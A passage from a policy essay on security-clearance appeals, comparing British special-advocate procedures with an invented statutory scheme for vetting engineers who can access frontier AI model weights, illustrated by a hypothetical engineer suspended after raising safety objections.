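Britain answers the first objection by splitting the hearing. The panel tries to give the appellant a summary of any secret evidence, and can offer her a special advocate to represent her in the part she cannot attend. One department put the typical cost of such a case at about £25,000. A special advocate is a poor substitute for her hearing the evidence herself, because once he has seen the secret material he normally cannot ask her about it. But he can ask where a report came from and whether anyone has checked it, which nobody could do for Bailey.

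Allan answered the second objection by saying that the panel only makes recommendations, so a department can always refuse to take the risk. This is a good answer if the department is honest, but it also lets a department head who is abusing the system decide whether to correct the abuse.

An agency could instead compensate a wronged employee but still deny her access to secrets. That protects her income without forcing anyone to trust her, but it also lets the agency settle the matter with money and avoid working with her again. Empower Oversight's *Client Summaries* (2025) reports that Marcus Allen's settlement entitled him to back pay and benefits, and that he resigned under it after the FBI had restored his clearance.

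### An illustration: one post with access to model weights

The following procedure is invented, and nobody has proposed it in this form. It applies the experience described above to the job of an engineer who can copy or move the weights of a leading AI model. About thirty people at her company have this access.

| Step | Who acts | What the company's head cannot do alone | What the government cannot do alone |
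|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Congress, in a published statute | Add a test of loyalty to the company | Add a test of politics by executive order |
| Decision | Two career adjudicators, whom the agency assigns by rota | Admit someone who failed, or reject someone who passed on security grounds | Choose or replace the adjudicators in a particular case |
| Emergency suspension | The company or the government, for 14 days on full pay | Extend it | Extend it |
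| Appeal | A retired judge, a former counterintelligence officer and an outside engineer, each appointed by a different body | Ignore the ruling | Ignore the ruling or withhold the file |
| Reporting | The appeal panel, to Congress every year | Keep a case out of the report | Keep a case out of the report |

The criteria would cover debts, foreign pressure, lies on the questionnaire and mishandled information, each with a demonstrated link to the risk of theft or sabotage. They would exclude opinions about the president, the company or AI policy, unless the person supported illegal violence.

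Suppose the engineer, Lena, argues for weeks that a new model is unsafe to release, and the chief executive calls her disgruntled and suspends her access. The adjudicators then have 14 days to find a fact that meets the criteria. An argument with her manager doesn't meet them, so if they find nothing else, she gets her access back. If they find that she has concealed a large loan from a foreign investor, they can extend the suspension, but they give her their reasons, and she can appeal with the help of a cleared lawyer. The panel also sees how the adjudicators treated other people with undisclosed loans.

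The panel's rulings would be binding, unlike those in Britain, because the procedure is meant to restrain the people most likely to ignore a recommendation. This makes a mistaken ruling more dangerous, but a two-person rule like the one in the SL5 draft would reduce the danger, since Lena could not move the weights without a colleague's approval even after she won.

The chief executive could still get around these safeguards by dismissing Lena for poor performance, since California employers can usually dismiss staff without giving a reason. The statute would have to let her take her dismissal to the panel if it came soon after she raised an objection. The government could also try to classify the weights, which would let the president argue that Congress could not bind him because of his constitutional authority over secrets. The procedure would also be weak if the president and the chief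 executive wanted to remove the same person. Each could support the other's account of why she was a risk, and the panel would have to discover that both were lying.
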